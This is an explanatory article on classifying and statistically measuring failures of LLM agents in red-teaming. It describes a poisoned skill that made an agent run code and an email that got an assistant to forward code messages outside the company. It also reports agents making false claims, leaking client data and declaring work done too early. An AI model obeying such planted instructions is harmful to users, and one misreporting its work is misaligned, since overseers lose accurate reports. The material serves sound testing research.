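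The lists agree much better about attacks. MITRE (2026) investigated a January case in which researchers put a poisoned skill, an add-on for OpenClaw, in a public registry. A hidden prompt in the skill made the agent run code on the user's computer. All three lists have an entry for this with "supply chain" in its name. But in Wang and colleagues' collection, most of the incidents that harmed somebody involved no attacker.

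Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share contributors. Microsoft worked with MITRE on the 2020 threat matrix that became ATLAS, and two members of Microsoft's AI Red Team sat on OWASP's review board.

### What a classification is good for

People who use different names for the same weakness can't easily compare results. Indirect prompt injection is "XPIA" at Microsoft and a form of "LLM prompt injection" in ATLAS, while OWASP usually treats it as a route to "agent goal hijack", which Sotiropoulos's slides also call "agent behavior hijack". The three taxonomies only partly provide a shared vocabulary.

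A taxonomy also helps testers notice what they have left out. Microsoft recommends a coverage matrix, a table that shows which tests a team has run for each failure category. An empty cell means either that the failure can't occur in that system or that nobody has tried to cause it. Testers who had spent a week on malicious calendar invitations would see that they had no tests for misinterpretation of instructions, and might then try asking the assistant to delete a draft.

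Red teams can use a failure's category to direct the finding to people who can fix it. An administrator can correct excessive permissions, while fixing memory poisoning requires a developer who controls what the agent stores. MITRE's OpenClaw report pairs techniques with defences for this reason, though in February 2026 it still listed the defence against an agent escaping its sandbox as under investigation.

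Perhaps the best reason to classify failures is to find patterns among rare ones. A firm that sees one strange incident a year can't tell whether it is part of a pattern, but twenty firms using the same labels might. MITRE mapped four OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS and found that several techniques recurred, including prompt injection and changes to the agent's configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls these techniques chokepoints, because attackers rely on them and a defence at one might stop several attacks. Pooling the incidents is sensible, but four is a very small sample, and all four came from security researchers, so the recurring techniques may partly reflect what researchers like to demonstrate.

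### Objections to taxonomies, and the replies

A fixed list can keep testers from seeing failures that aren't on it. Microsoft's original 27 categories included none devoted to agents that read a screen, so a team working through them would have had no particular reason to try hiding text on one. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes that can occur without an attacker in groups of agents controlled by one organisation. One is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. Neither Microsoft's first version nor the OWASP list has a separate entry for it.

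Experts revise these taxonomies. Microsoft called its first version an iteration, and ATLAS now has monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter report that one project helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Revision helps, but someone must first discover the new failure without the list's help, and Microsoft's update came 14 months after the original. Between updates, a team can keep a row for findings that fit no category and review it after each campaign.

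Expert categories may also be wrong. Microsoft concedes that its first version was largely forward-looking, and says that a year of operations "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and turned up failures nobody had anticipated. It is to the taxonomy's credit that Microsoft tested its predictions and admitted that some had failed. But the announcement doesn't name the falsified predictions and describes only additions to the list, so a team using the first version can't tell which tests to drop. It is also unclear what would falsify a category, because a year without a successful case of agent impersonation doesn't prove that impersonation is impossible.

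Overlapping categories cause more trouble when teams count failures than when they search for them. In the second version of Microsoft's taxonomy, a poisoned tool description fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. In Sotiropoulos's slides, the explanations of memory poisoning and cascading failures are almost identical, perhaps by mistake. During a search, overlap leads to a duplicated test. But if one team files ten poisoned tool descriptions under supply chain compromise and another files ten under MCP abuse, they will report different leading problems. Teams can reduce the confusion by recording the attack, the weakness and the effect in separate fields.

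The most serious practical worry is that filling in the matrix will replace the search for failures. One half-hearted attempt per category fills every cell, and the finished table looks the same as one that took months. Microsoft says its taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It tells developers to consider whether each failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. This is good advice, but in the same post Microsoft tells red teams to treat the seven new categories as mandatory. OWASP launched its list with a programme that offers certification to organisations that put the list into practice. Managers who want a certificate have a reason to prefer a full table to a difficult search. Recording the number of attempts behind each cell would at least show which categories were barely tested.

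### What a repeatability field would add

The number of attempts doesn't show whether a failure repeats, and expert taxonomies seldom record this. They group failures by type of attack, weakness or harm, so a failure that occurs on every run can share a category with one that occurs once in a hundred runs.

The closest thing to such a record is the maturity level in ATLAS. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. MITRE proposes maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world. But a technique can reach the top level after a single success, however many attempts came before it.

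Two of the OpenClaw cases differ in how reliably the attack should work. In one, a malicious link exploited flaws in OpenClaw's server to change the agent's settings and take over the computer. This should work nearly every time on an unpatched version, because it depends on ordinary software. The other attack depended on the model following instructions hidden in a web page, which it may do on one run and not on the next. MITRE rates both the escape to the host computer and prompt injection as "demonstrated".

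A repeatability field could record the conditions the testers held fixed, the number of runs and failures, and the results with reworded attacks. Microsoft's case study of memory poisoning shows why the conditions matter. The testers built an email assistant on GPT-4o and let it decide what to remember. They sent it one email telling it to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address, then sent ordinary messages. The attack worked in 4 of 10 cases. In the other 6, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. When the testers changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory, the attack's success rate rose above 80%.

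The label "memory poisoning" is correct for both results, but it leaves out why most of the attacks failed, which was only that the assistant was neglecting its memory. A developer who fixed that neglect to make the assistant more helpful would have roughly doubled the attacker's success rate. The test set contained ten different emails about code. If each was tried once, the figure of 4 in 10 could mean that some emails trigger the forwarding every time or that all of them trigger it occasionally. Running each email 20 times would separate these explanations.

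The field belongs in the record of each finding, not in the category's definition, because a category such as memory poisoning has no single failure probability. For the same reason, anyone pooling findings from several firms should combine counts only where test conditions are similar enough.

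## Failure taxonomies built from recorded runs

Expert lists are based largely on what their contributors had seen or expected. Researchers can instead collect the traces of many runs, read them without a preset list of categories, and name the failures they find, so that every category comes from at least one real run. Sociologists developed this approach, known as grounded theory, for interviews and field notes. The method also produces counts of failures, which the expert lists lack, but these are easy to misread.

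### How researchers turn traces into categories

Building a taxonomy starts with collecting traces, preferably from several agents and many kinds of task, because people can only find failures that occur in the recorded runs. Two or more people then read a sample and write a short note, called a code, beside each thing that goes wrong. This step is called open coding, and the coders do it without a fixed list of failures. For the email assistant that sometimes deletes the wrong contract, a coder might write "deleted the signed copy", "didn't open either file first" and "told the user the job was done".

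The coders then merge codes that describe the same kind of failure. "Didn't open either file first" and "guessed the client's address" might both become "acted without checking". They keep reading until new traces yield no new codes, and then write a codebook with a definition and an example for each category and rules for borderline cases, such as whether an agent that opens the wrong file has checked.

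To find out whether the definitions are clear, two coders label the same traces separately and compare their answers. The plain percentage of agreement is a poor guide when a failure is rare, since two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

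Suppose Anna and Ben each decide whether 100 traces show an agent acting without checking.

| | Ben says yes | Ben says no |
|---|---|---|
| Anna says yes | 20 | 10 |
| Anna says no | 10 | 60 |

Anna and Ben agree on 80 of the 100 traces. Each says yes to 30% of them, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 9% of the time and both say no 49% of the time, for 58% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each had marked only 3 traces in 100, with one in common, they would have agreed on 96 traces but had a kappa of 0.31.

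When kappa is low, the coders discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definitions and try again on fresh traces. A high kappa shows that they apply the definitions in the same way, but they can still share a mistake.

Reading traces is slow because a single trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers therefore often have a language model label the remaining traces using the codebook, and compare its labels with human labels on traces that were not used to write its instructions. If the model misses half the cases in a category, labeling more traces will not fix the count for that category, but researchers can correct for the error as described in the section on planning a campaign.

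### What the coders found

The best-known taxonomy of this kind covers teams of agents that divide a task among themselves. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular frameworks for building such teams. They derived their taxonomy, called MAST, from 150 traces with expert annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design (such as an unclear role for one agent), misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. Cemri and colleagues also built a model-based labeller and published a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces.

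A kappa of 0.88 is high, but the definitions came from repeated rounds of agreement testing, so a newcomer with only the codebook might agree with the annotators less often.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the three groups' shares from an earlier version of the work as about 42%, 37% and 21%. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found and don't measure how often runs fail. A team of agents that fails in half its runs could have the same shares as one that fails once in a thousand runs.

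Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, studied single agents and analysed all the traces by hand. There were 900 of them, 30 from each of three models on each of ten office tasks, such as copying certain lines out of a long text file or finding a figure in a database. Roig started without categories and took the models one at a time, checking whether patterns that turned up in a later model had also occurred in the earlier ones. Four patterns recurred across the models:

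- Agents acted before looking, for example by guessing how a database was organised when they could have inspected it.
- When something they had been asked about did not exist, agents substituted a plausible alternative.
- Irrelevant data, such as extra tables in the database, drew agents into wrong conclusions.
- On demanding tasks, execution broke down. Agents wrote malformed tool calls, repeated themselves endlessly or recovered from some errors but not others.

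The benchmark graded only outcomes, so its scores would have hidden some of this behaviour. An agent that correctly guessed the name of a database column would pass, although the same habit would make it fail on another database.

Roig points out that a score of 75% doesn't show whether the remaining failures are random or systematic. The 900 traces provide only part of the answer, because every trial used new file names and data. The 30 traces from one task are therefore 30 related test cases with one run each. A few cases might fail every time, or all of them might fail occasionally, as with the ten emails in Microsoft's memory-poisoning test.

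*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent dealing with a seller's. Each agent ran in its own container with private documents and could reach the others only by message. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using current harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

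The researchers coded the traces in three passes. First, a program tagged simple events, such as whether an agent had looked at the directory of other agents. People then applied open coding to the traces until the categories stopped changing. Finally, the researchers checked the important tags against logs of what happened in each container. This last pass could expose false accounts. In one legal task, for example, the lead agent said that nobody had provided an expert's report, but another agent had the report and the lead agent had never asked for it.

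The taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and staying faithful to the person the agent represents. A scorer that checks only the finished document would miss many of them, since an agent can leak its client's confidential data and still deliver a correct document.

The study is good evidence of which failures occur but poor evidence of how often, because Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, not as a benchmark, and nearly half of them are legal tasks. Still, no agent in the 2,500 runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, whatever the harness or model. Some runs may have offered little occasion to do so, but a pattern without exception across that many runs is about as strong evidence of a systematic fault as a trace study can provide.

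### Testing a category by changing the system

Most failure categories include a guess about the cause, which researchers can test by changing the conditions of the run. For example, giving an agent instructions for its tools should help if it failed because it lacked them, but should make little difference if it failed because it planned badly.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, classified the failures of agents that break into computers with the owner's permission. Two researchers independently coded 200 traces in which the agent did not complete its task, 40 from each of five systems, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. In Type A failures, called capability gaps, the agent has the right idea but carries it out badly, for example by writing a command with the wrong syntax. In Type B failures, called complexity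 barriers, the agent has used its tools successfully but still fails, for example because it forgets a password it found earlier or spends all its effort on one route. Type A made up 42% of the failures and Type B 58%.

The coders assigned these labels before anyone changed the agents. If they had waited and based the labels on which failures the new tools fixed, the claim that tools fix Type A failures would have been true by definition.

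The researchers then gave one of the systems the tool documentation it had lacked, and its completion rate on 104 short web tasks rose from 27% to 38%. These figures are the best of three trials, which overstates the typical performance of an agent whose results vary. But in later experiments the rate on these tasks varied by only 2 or 3 points between trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise.

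A separate experiment gives the clearest evidence that Type B persists. Adding a layer of tools to a basic agent raised completion of the web tasks from 54% to 68%. On a network of five linked machines, where an attack needs a long chain of steps, the agent took over two machines with or without the tools. It took over four only after the researchers also added a planning method and a separate memory. The network test was small, but its result is what one would expect from the two categories.

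The improvements were smaller than the classification suggests. According to Deng and colleagues, 68% of the failures on the web tasks were Type A, and better tooling would fix them. Yet the documentation cut the failure rate only from 73% to 62%, a reduction of about 15%, and the tool layer in the second experiment cut it from 46% to 32%, or about 30%. Perhaps the additions covered only some of what was missing, or the 68% applies better to the other systems. Agents that get past a malformed command may also often fail a few steps later for a different reason that doesn't appear in the original trace.

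Deng and colleagues also claim the reverse result, that a mechanism for estimating task difficulty cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged. These figures make sense only as rates over a fixed set of attempts. If they were shares of the remaining failures, the Type A share would have risen as the Type B share fell.

Sometimes changing the wording of a task is enough to test a failure. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, agents often contacted nobody, even though they had a directory of the others. When the task text named the agent that held a missing document, they contacted it. This finding is more useful to a tester than a label such as "poor collaboration" because the tester can make the failure appear or disappear by changing the wording.

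### Refusals that were really server errors

Labels can be wrong even when a program assigns them by fixed rules. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran four models 100 times each against a deliberately vulnerable server. The prompt, the harness and the target's configuration stayed the same, so each model's 100 runs are repeats of one test case. A program put each run into exactly one category.

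| Outcome of the run | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | qwen2.5-coder:14b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into all three services | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Cut short by provider errors | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared the job finished too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Gave up within three steps | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Reached the step limit | 0 | 7 | 23 | 3 |

An earlier draft of the paper had no row for provider errors and reported that Claude had refused on safety grounds in 42% of runs. The figure was wrong because the harness recorded almost any failed reply from Anthropic's servers as a refusal and, after the first two steps, ended the run.

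Erdem went through the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals contained the same server overload message. The messages had arrived in about half a second, while real answers took at least two seconds. In one run, the model had already worked through four steps under the same prompt before the supposed refusal. Other developers had reported the same error during those hours.

The correction reverses the paper's conclusion about safety. No model refused in any of the 400 runs, at least under a prompt that described the attack as an authorised test. A shortage of server capacity stopped Claude's attack in four runs out of ten, which the draft would have led readers to credit to Claude's training.

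It also changes the estimate of how reliably the model attacks. Errors occurred in 42 of Claude's runs, 3 of which recovered and succeeded. The other 58 runs all succeeded. The success rate is 61% over all runs and 100% over the runs without an error, though 58 successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure probability of about 6%. Someone relying on the original labels would have concluded that the model failed sporadically, when it had not failed at all.

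Infrastructure failures therefore need their own label, covering overloaded servers, timeouts and crashes of the test environment, before anyone calculates a rate. The report should state how many runs the label applies to. Repeating those runs is usually better than dropping them. Longer runs make more calls to the provider and so are more likely to hit an error. Dropping the affected runs thus tends to remove the long ones, which may be the runs in which the agent was struggling.

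Comparing early and late runs can expose this kind of problem. Claude broke into the web service in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, while the other models showed no such trend. If the agent and the target are supposed to be constant, a drop that large suggests that something else has changed.

The opposite error is also possible, as with the empty safety-filter replies that Wang and colleagues excluded from their harm rate. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, gaps in the logs could cause an automatic tag to mislabel an agent's real action as fabricated.

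Format errors are also worth labeling separately. *MASLab* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers from runs in which a team of agents produced no final answer because a model's text was not in the required format. In one team, picked for its unusual results, format errors caused 53% of the failures on a set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Anyone who marked all of these as wrong answers would underestimate the model's ability at mathematics, and might replace the model when a more tolerant parser would have recovered some of the answers.

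### Where coded traces mislead

Recorded runs labeled by failure type have the same strengths as case reports, but problems usually arise when people assume the table of categories describes agents in general.

The choice of tasks largely determines that table. In the penetration-testing study, 68% of failures on the web tasks were Type A, but 79% of those on the network of linked machines were Type B. The overall split of 42% Type A to 58% Type B depends on how many traces the researchers drew from each benchmark. Had they sampled only web tasks, they would have named Type A as the main problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its categories come from the datasets, models and team structures in its collection.

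That taxonomy also covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and the 200 penetration-testing traces were all failures. Studying only failed runs is an efficient way to find failure modes, but it can't show which behaviors cause the failures. For example, if an agent ignores a colleague's message in 60% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones, someone who checks only the failed runs could mistake this behavior for a cause.

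Coders can also mistake a symptom for a cause. In Erdem's study, 23 of GPT-4o-mini's runs reached the step limit before finishing the job. That label doesn't distinguish runs that needed a few more steps from runs that were repeating themselves. One of Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents said it had no access to the web, and a coder who read only its messages might have written "missing tool". Its browser was switched off, but it could have fetched the page through the command shell, so the fault was its mistaken belief about its own abilities. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a taxonomy by Greyling that sorts failures by the part of the harness an engineer should repair. This is practical, but a coder can often only guess which repair would work until somebody tries it.

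A single trace often contains several faults. The email assistant might misread a request, delete a file without opening it and then report success. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* allows several labels per trace for this reason. If each run can have only one label, as in Erdem's table, the order of the rules determines which fault gets counted, and fixing the most common fault may just move runs into the next category. With several labels, the percentages can add up to more than 100, and it helps to mark which fault came first, because fixing it may also remove the later ones.

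Finally, even a careful reading of one trace can't show whether the failure would happen again. In all 100 of Gemini's runs in Erdem's study, the server ignored pings, the short signals that a scanner sends to see whether a machine is switched on. In 8 runs, Gemini's scan reported that the machine seemed to be down, and the model gave up. In the other 92, it carried on and broke in. A coder who had only one of the eight failed traces could reasonably name the blocked pings as the cause, without being able to see that Gemini usually broke in despite them.

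## A statistical model of failures that repeat and failures that do not

To interpret repeated runs, testers need a simple model in which each test case has its own failure probability p. This probability is near 1 for a systematic fault and much lower for a sporadic failure. In cases where the agent is safe, p is 0 or too small for anyone to have seen a failure. Testers assembling a campaign in effect sample from a large population of possible cases, so their results depend on both the average p in that population and how p varies from case to case.

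### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose testers write 100 cases for an email assistant and run each one 10 times. They count 50 failures in 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 5%. Two different agents could produce that rate. Agent A fails every time on 5 cases and never on the other 95. Agent B fails with probability p = 0.05 on each run of every case.

| Failures in 10 runs | Cases for agent A | Cases for agent B, on average |
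|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 40 of agent B's cases fail at least once, compared with 5 of agent A's. Agent A's developer has five specific defects to look for. Agent B's developer will learn little from the list of failed cases, since a second campaign would produce a different list. That developer should instead look for something all the cases share, such as a tendency to act on files without opening them.

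If the testers had run each case only once, they would have seen 5 failures from agent A and probably 3 to 7 from agent B, so they could not have told the agents apart.

Real agents usually have both kinds of failure. Agent C, for example, fails every time on 4 cases, fails with probability p = 0.05 on another 20, and never fails on the remaining 76. It also averages 50 failures in 1,000 runs, and about 12 of its cases fail at least once.

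### At least one failure in k tries

The chance that one run does not fail is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of k runs fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one of agent B's cases is run 10 times, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Butler and Finelli apply the same formula to control programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. These programs may process 10 to 100 inputs a second, so they have many chances to fail and cause harm even when p is tiny.

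| p | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who can make 299 has a 95% chance. An attacker who can retry can therefore reliably exploit a failure that looks minor in a single test.

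Halving a small p only means that the attacker needs about twice as many attempts on average, which may take little extra effort if a script sends the messages. Limiting the number of attempts can protect the system more. If the system locks the sender out after 10 tries, an attack with p = 0.01 has about a 10% chance of succeeding, at least until the attacker finds another address.

The formula also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. If an agent never fails but the scorer wrongly reports a failure in 1% of runs, 63% of cases will have at least one reported failure after 100 runs each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open whether something similar happens in real data, where some of the extra successes from repeating a request may be incoherent answers that the scorer let through. Anyone who reports an at-least-once rate should therefore read a sample of the runs behind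 it.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who test agents on ordinary tasks usually count successes. Their two standard measures have confusingly similar names.

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks.

pass@k suits work in which somebody can check the results and keep the good one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for short programs that automatic tests could check. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for simulated customer service, where the agent has to get each customer's request right the first time. Their strongest agent, which used the 2024 model GPT-4o, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try. It completed only about 25% of them eight times in a row.

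The two measures separate agents A and B, which a single-run score cannot do:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in one run | 95% | 95% |
| pass@10 | 95% | almost 100% |
| pass^10 | 95% | 60% |

The terms pass@k and pass^k are ambiguous in red teaming because a "pass" can mean either a successful attack or a safe run. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts is pass@k under the first convention and 1 − pass^k under the second, so a report needs to state which one it uses.

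Testers estimate both measures from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then, for one task,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The second formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fifth power instead gives 33%. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is biased. The shortcut uses the observed rate in place of the true p, and small samples often miss rare outcomes. For example, 60% of agent B's cases show no failures in 10 runs, so the shortcut would put their failure rate at zero.

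*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the formula for pass@k requires independent runs of the same task and an n reasonably large compared with k. It also warns against treating the test cases in a single submission as repeated attempts. Running 100 different cases once each gives n = 1 for every case, which is too few to estimate either measure beyond k = 1.

The best temperature can also depend on k. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Variation may also help an attacker who hopes for one bad reply, so a test at temperature 0.2 might understate the risk of an agent that runs at 0.8.

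### Why averaging p first overstates the result

Putting the average p of 0.05 into the at-least-once formula gives 99% for 100 tries. This is right for agent B, but the true figure for agent A is 5%, because its failures always occur on the same five cases.

The error is always in this direction because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens out as p increases. Cases with a high p therefore add less to the result than their share of the failures suggests. The correct method is to apply the formula to each case and then average the results. The two methods agree only if every case has the same p or if k is 1.

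Data from a coding benchmark show how large the error can be. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would solve about 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% of them all five times.

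| Measure | Same probability for every task | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| pass@5 | 88% | 52.9% |
| pass^5 | 0.5% | 15.5% |

Some tasks must therefore be much easier for this agent than others. On about 37% of tasks, the difference between pass@5 and pass^5, the agent succeeds in some of its five runs and fails in others. The same method can be applied to harmful actions, but these figures can't, because they measure success at coding.

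Over many attempts, the cases with a very small p matter most. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined why success rates keep rising slowly over thousands of attempts. For any one problem, the chance of having had no success shrinks by the same factor with every attempt, so it soon becomes negligible. Averaged over a set of problems, this chance shrinks much more slowly, because a few problems with a tiny p take far more attempts than the rest. The researchers found this pattern in both mathematics problems and harmful requests that models were supposed to refuse.

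### Rerunning a failure

Testers can rerun a failed case to learn whether the failure is systematic or random. One simple rule is to make five fresh runs and call the failure systematic if at least three fail. The next table gives the probabilities for different values of p.

| True p | At least 3 failures in 5 | No failures in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
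| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

The rule separates p = 0.9 from p = 0.1 very well, but at p = 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss. The last column shows the risk of closing reports as "could not reproduce". A failure with p = 0.05 has about a three in four chance of not reappearing in five reruns, and it will still be there when the agent goes into use.

The run that revealed the failure should not count as one of the five. Testers chose the case because that run failed, so it would count as a failure whatever the value of p. With p = 0.1 and the discovery run included, only two of the four fresh runs need to fail, and the chance of wrongly calling the failure systematic rises from 0.9% to 5%. Including the discovery run also inflates the estimated failure rate. When p = 0.05, the discovery run and four fresh runs give an average estimate of 24%.

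The same bias can make a useless repair look good. After ten runs of each case, about nine of agent B's cases will have failed at least twice, with an average recorded rate of 21%. A developer might pick those nine as the worst, change the system prompt and run them again. Their failure rate will drop to about 5% even if the change did nothing, because 5% was always their true rate. The developer could catch the mistake by rerunning the old version alongside the new one.

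Running each case once also finds systematic faults more reliably than sporadic ones, so the findings are a poor guide to the mix of faults in the agent. One pass through agent C's 100 cases finds all 4 systematic faults and, on average, 1 of the 20 sporadic ones. Testers who see five findings, four of which repeat on every run, might conclude that the agent's failures are mostly systematic, even though the sporadic cases outnumber the systematic ones by five to one.

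### The beta-binomial model

Agents A and B are extremes. To describe agents in between, statisticians often assume that p follows a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two positive numbers, α and β. The average p is α / (α + β). If α + β is very small, nearly all cases have a p close to 0 or 1, as with agent A. If α + β is very large, nearly all cases have a p close to the average, as with agent B.

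If each case then goes through n independent runs, the number of failures follows a beta-binomial distribution. The probability that a case fails exactly c times is

C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which is available in any statistics package. Testers choose the α and β that make their observed counts most likely. The predicted share of cases that fail at least once in k runs is

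1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

An agent D with α = 0.1 and β = 1.9 also has an average p of 0.05, so a single-run test could not distinguish it from the others.

| Share of cases that fail at least once | Agent A | Agent D | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 run | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| In 10 runs | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| In 100 runs | 5% | 34% | 99% |
| In 1,000 runs | 5% | 48% | over 99.9% |

The model also estimates p for an individual case. After c failures in n runs, the estimate is (α + c) / (α + β + n). For agent D, a case with 3 failures in 10 runs gets 26%, a little below the raw 30%. A case with no failures in 10 runs gets 0.8%, which is more believable than zero. A case that failed on its only run gets 37%, so a tester who knows D's α and β should expect a newly discovered failure to recur in just over a third of reruns. The figure would be 100% for agent A and 5% for agent B.

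*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to problems that a model has not yet solved. Each round removes mostly easy problems, so the rest have a lower p on average. Similarly, if testers in a red-team campaign set aside each case once it has failed, new failures become rarer with every round even though nobody has improved the agent. For agent D, the average p among cases that survive 10 rounds is 0.8%, down from 5%.

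Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested how well the statistical model predicts the results of long series of attacks from short ones. They used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two older chat models and two scorers. They used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests on which the attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries, and their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. When each request's observed success rate was simply put into the formula for at least one success, the predictions were off by about 12 points. They were nearly always too low, because a request with no successes in 100 tries got a predicted risk of zero.

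They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. One method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Someone who compares attacks or defences by single-run results could therefore pick the wrong one if the real attacker tries many times.

The fitted α and β describe one set of cases and one test setup, as Feng and colleagues point out, so testers can't carry them over to another agent. A single beta curve may also fit badly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports one group of cases that failed on nearly every try and a long tail that failed rarely, and it adds a separate group with p = 0 to the model. Testing can't confirm that this group exists, because a case with p = 0 will look the same as one with p = 0.00001 in any practical number of runs. Including the group makes little difference to a prediction for 200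 tries, but it could make a large difference for a million.

### When no run fails

If a case fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, the email assistant deleted the wrong contract in 3 runs out of 100. After a repair, testers would need about 100 clean runs, which give a bound of 3%, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen at all.

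Some published bounds are slightly higher because they use a two-sided 95% interval, which gives about 3.7/n. Another common method, the bootstrap, resamples the observed results to see how much they vary. It does not work here, because resampling a list without failures only produces more lists without failures, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

The bound depends on what the testers repeated. Suppose they run 100 cases 10 times each and see no failures in 1,000 runs. The average p over those 100 cases is then below about 0.3%. But each case has had only 10 runs, so any one of them could still have a p of about 25%. If the testers want to generalise to cases they did not write, and they suspect that faults are all-or-nothing as in agent A, the nine extra runs of each case add no information. They have only 100 independent observations, and up to 3% of the cases in the wider population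 could fail every time.

This last inference also requires that the 100 cases be a random sample of that population, which red-team cases almost never are.

### How much reliability testing can prove

Under the rule of three, demonstrating very high reliability takes a very large number of clean runs. An assistant that carries out 10,000 deletions a day handles about 3.65 million a year. If its owner will accept one wrong deletion a year, p must be below about 1 in 3.65 million, and demonstrating that takes about 11 million clean runs. At a minute per run, they would take 21 years one after another. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total cost of the runs.

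Engineers of life-critical software faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. An agent that handles three requests a day might qualify if each test takes only a few minutes.

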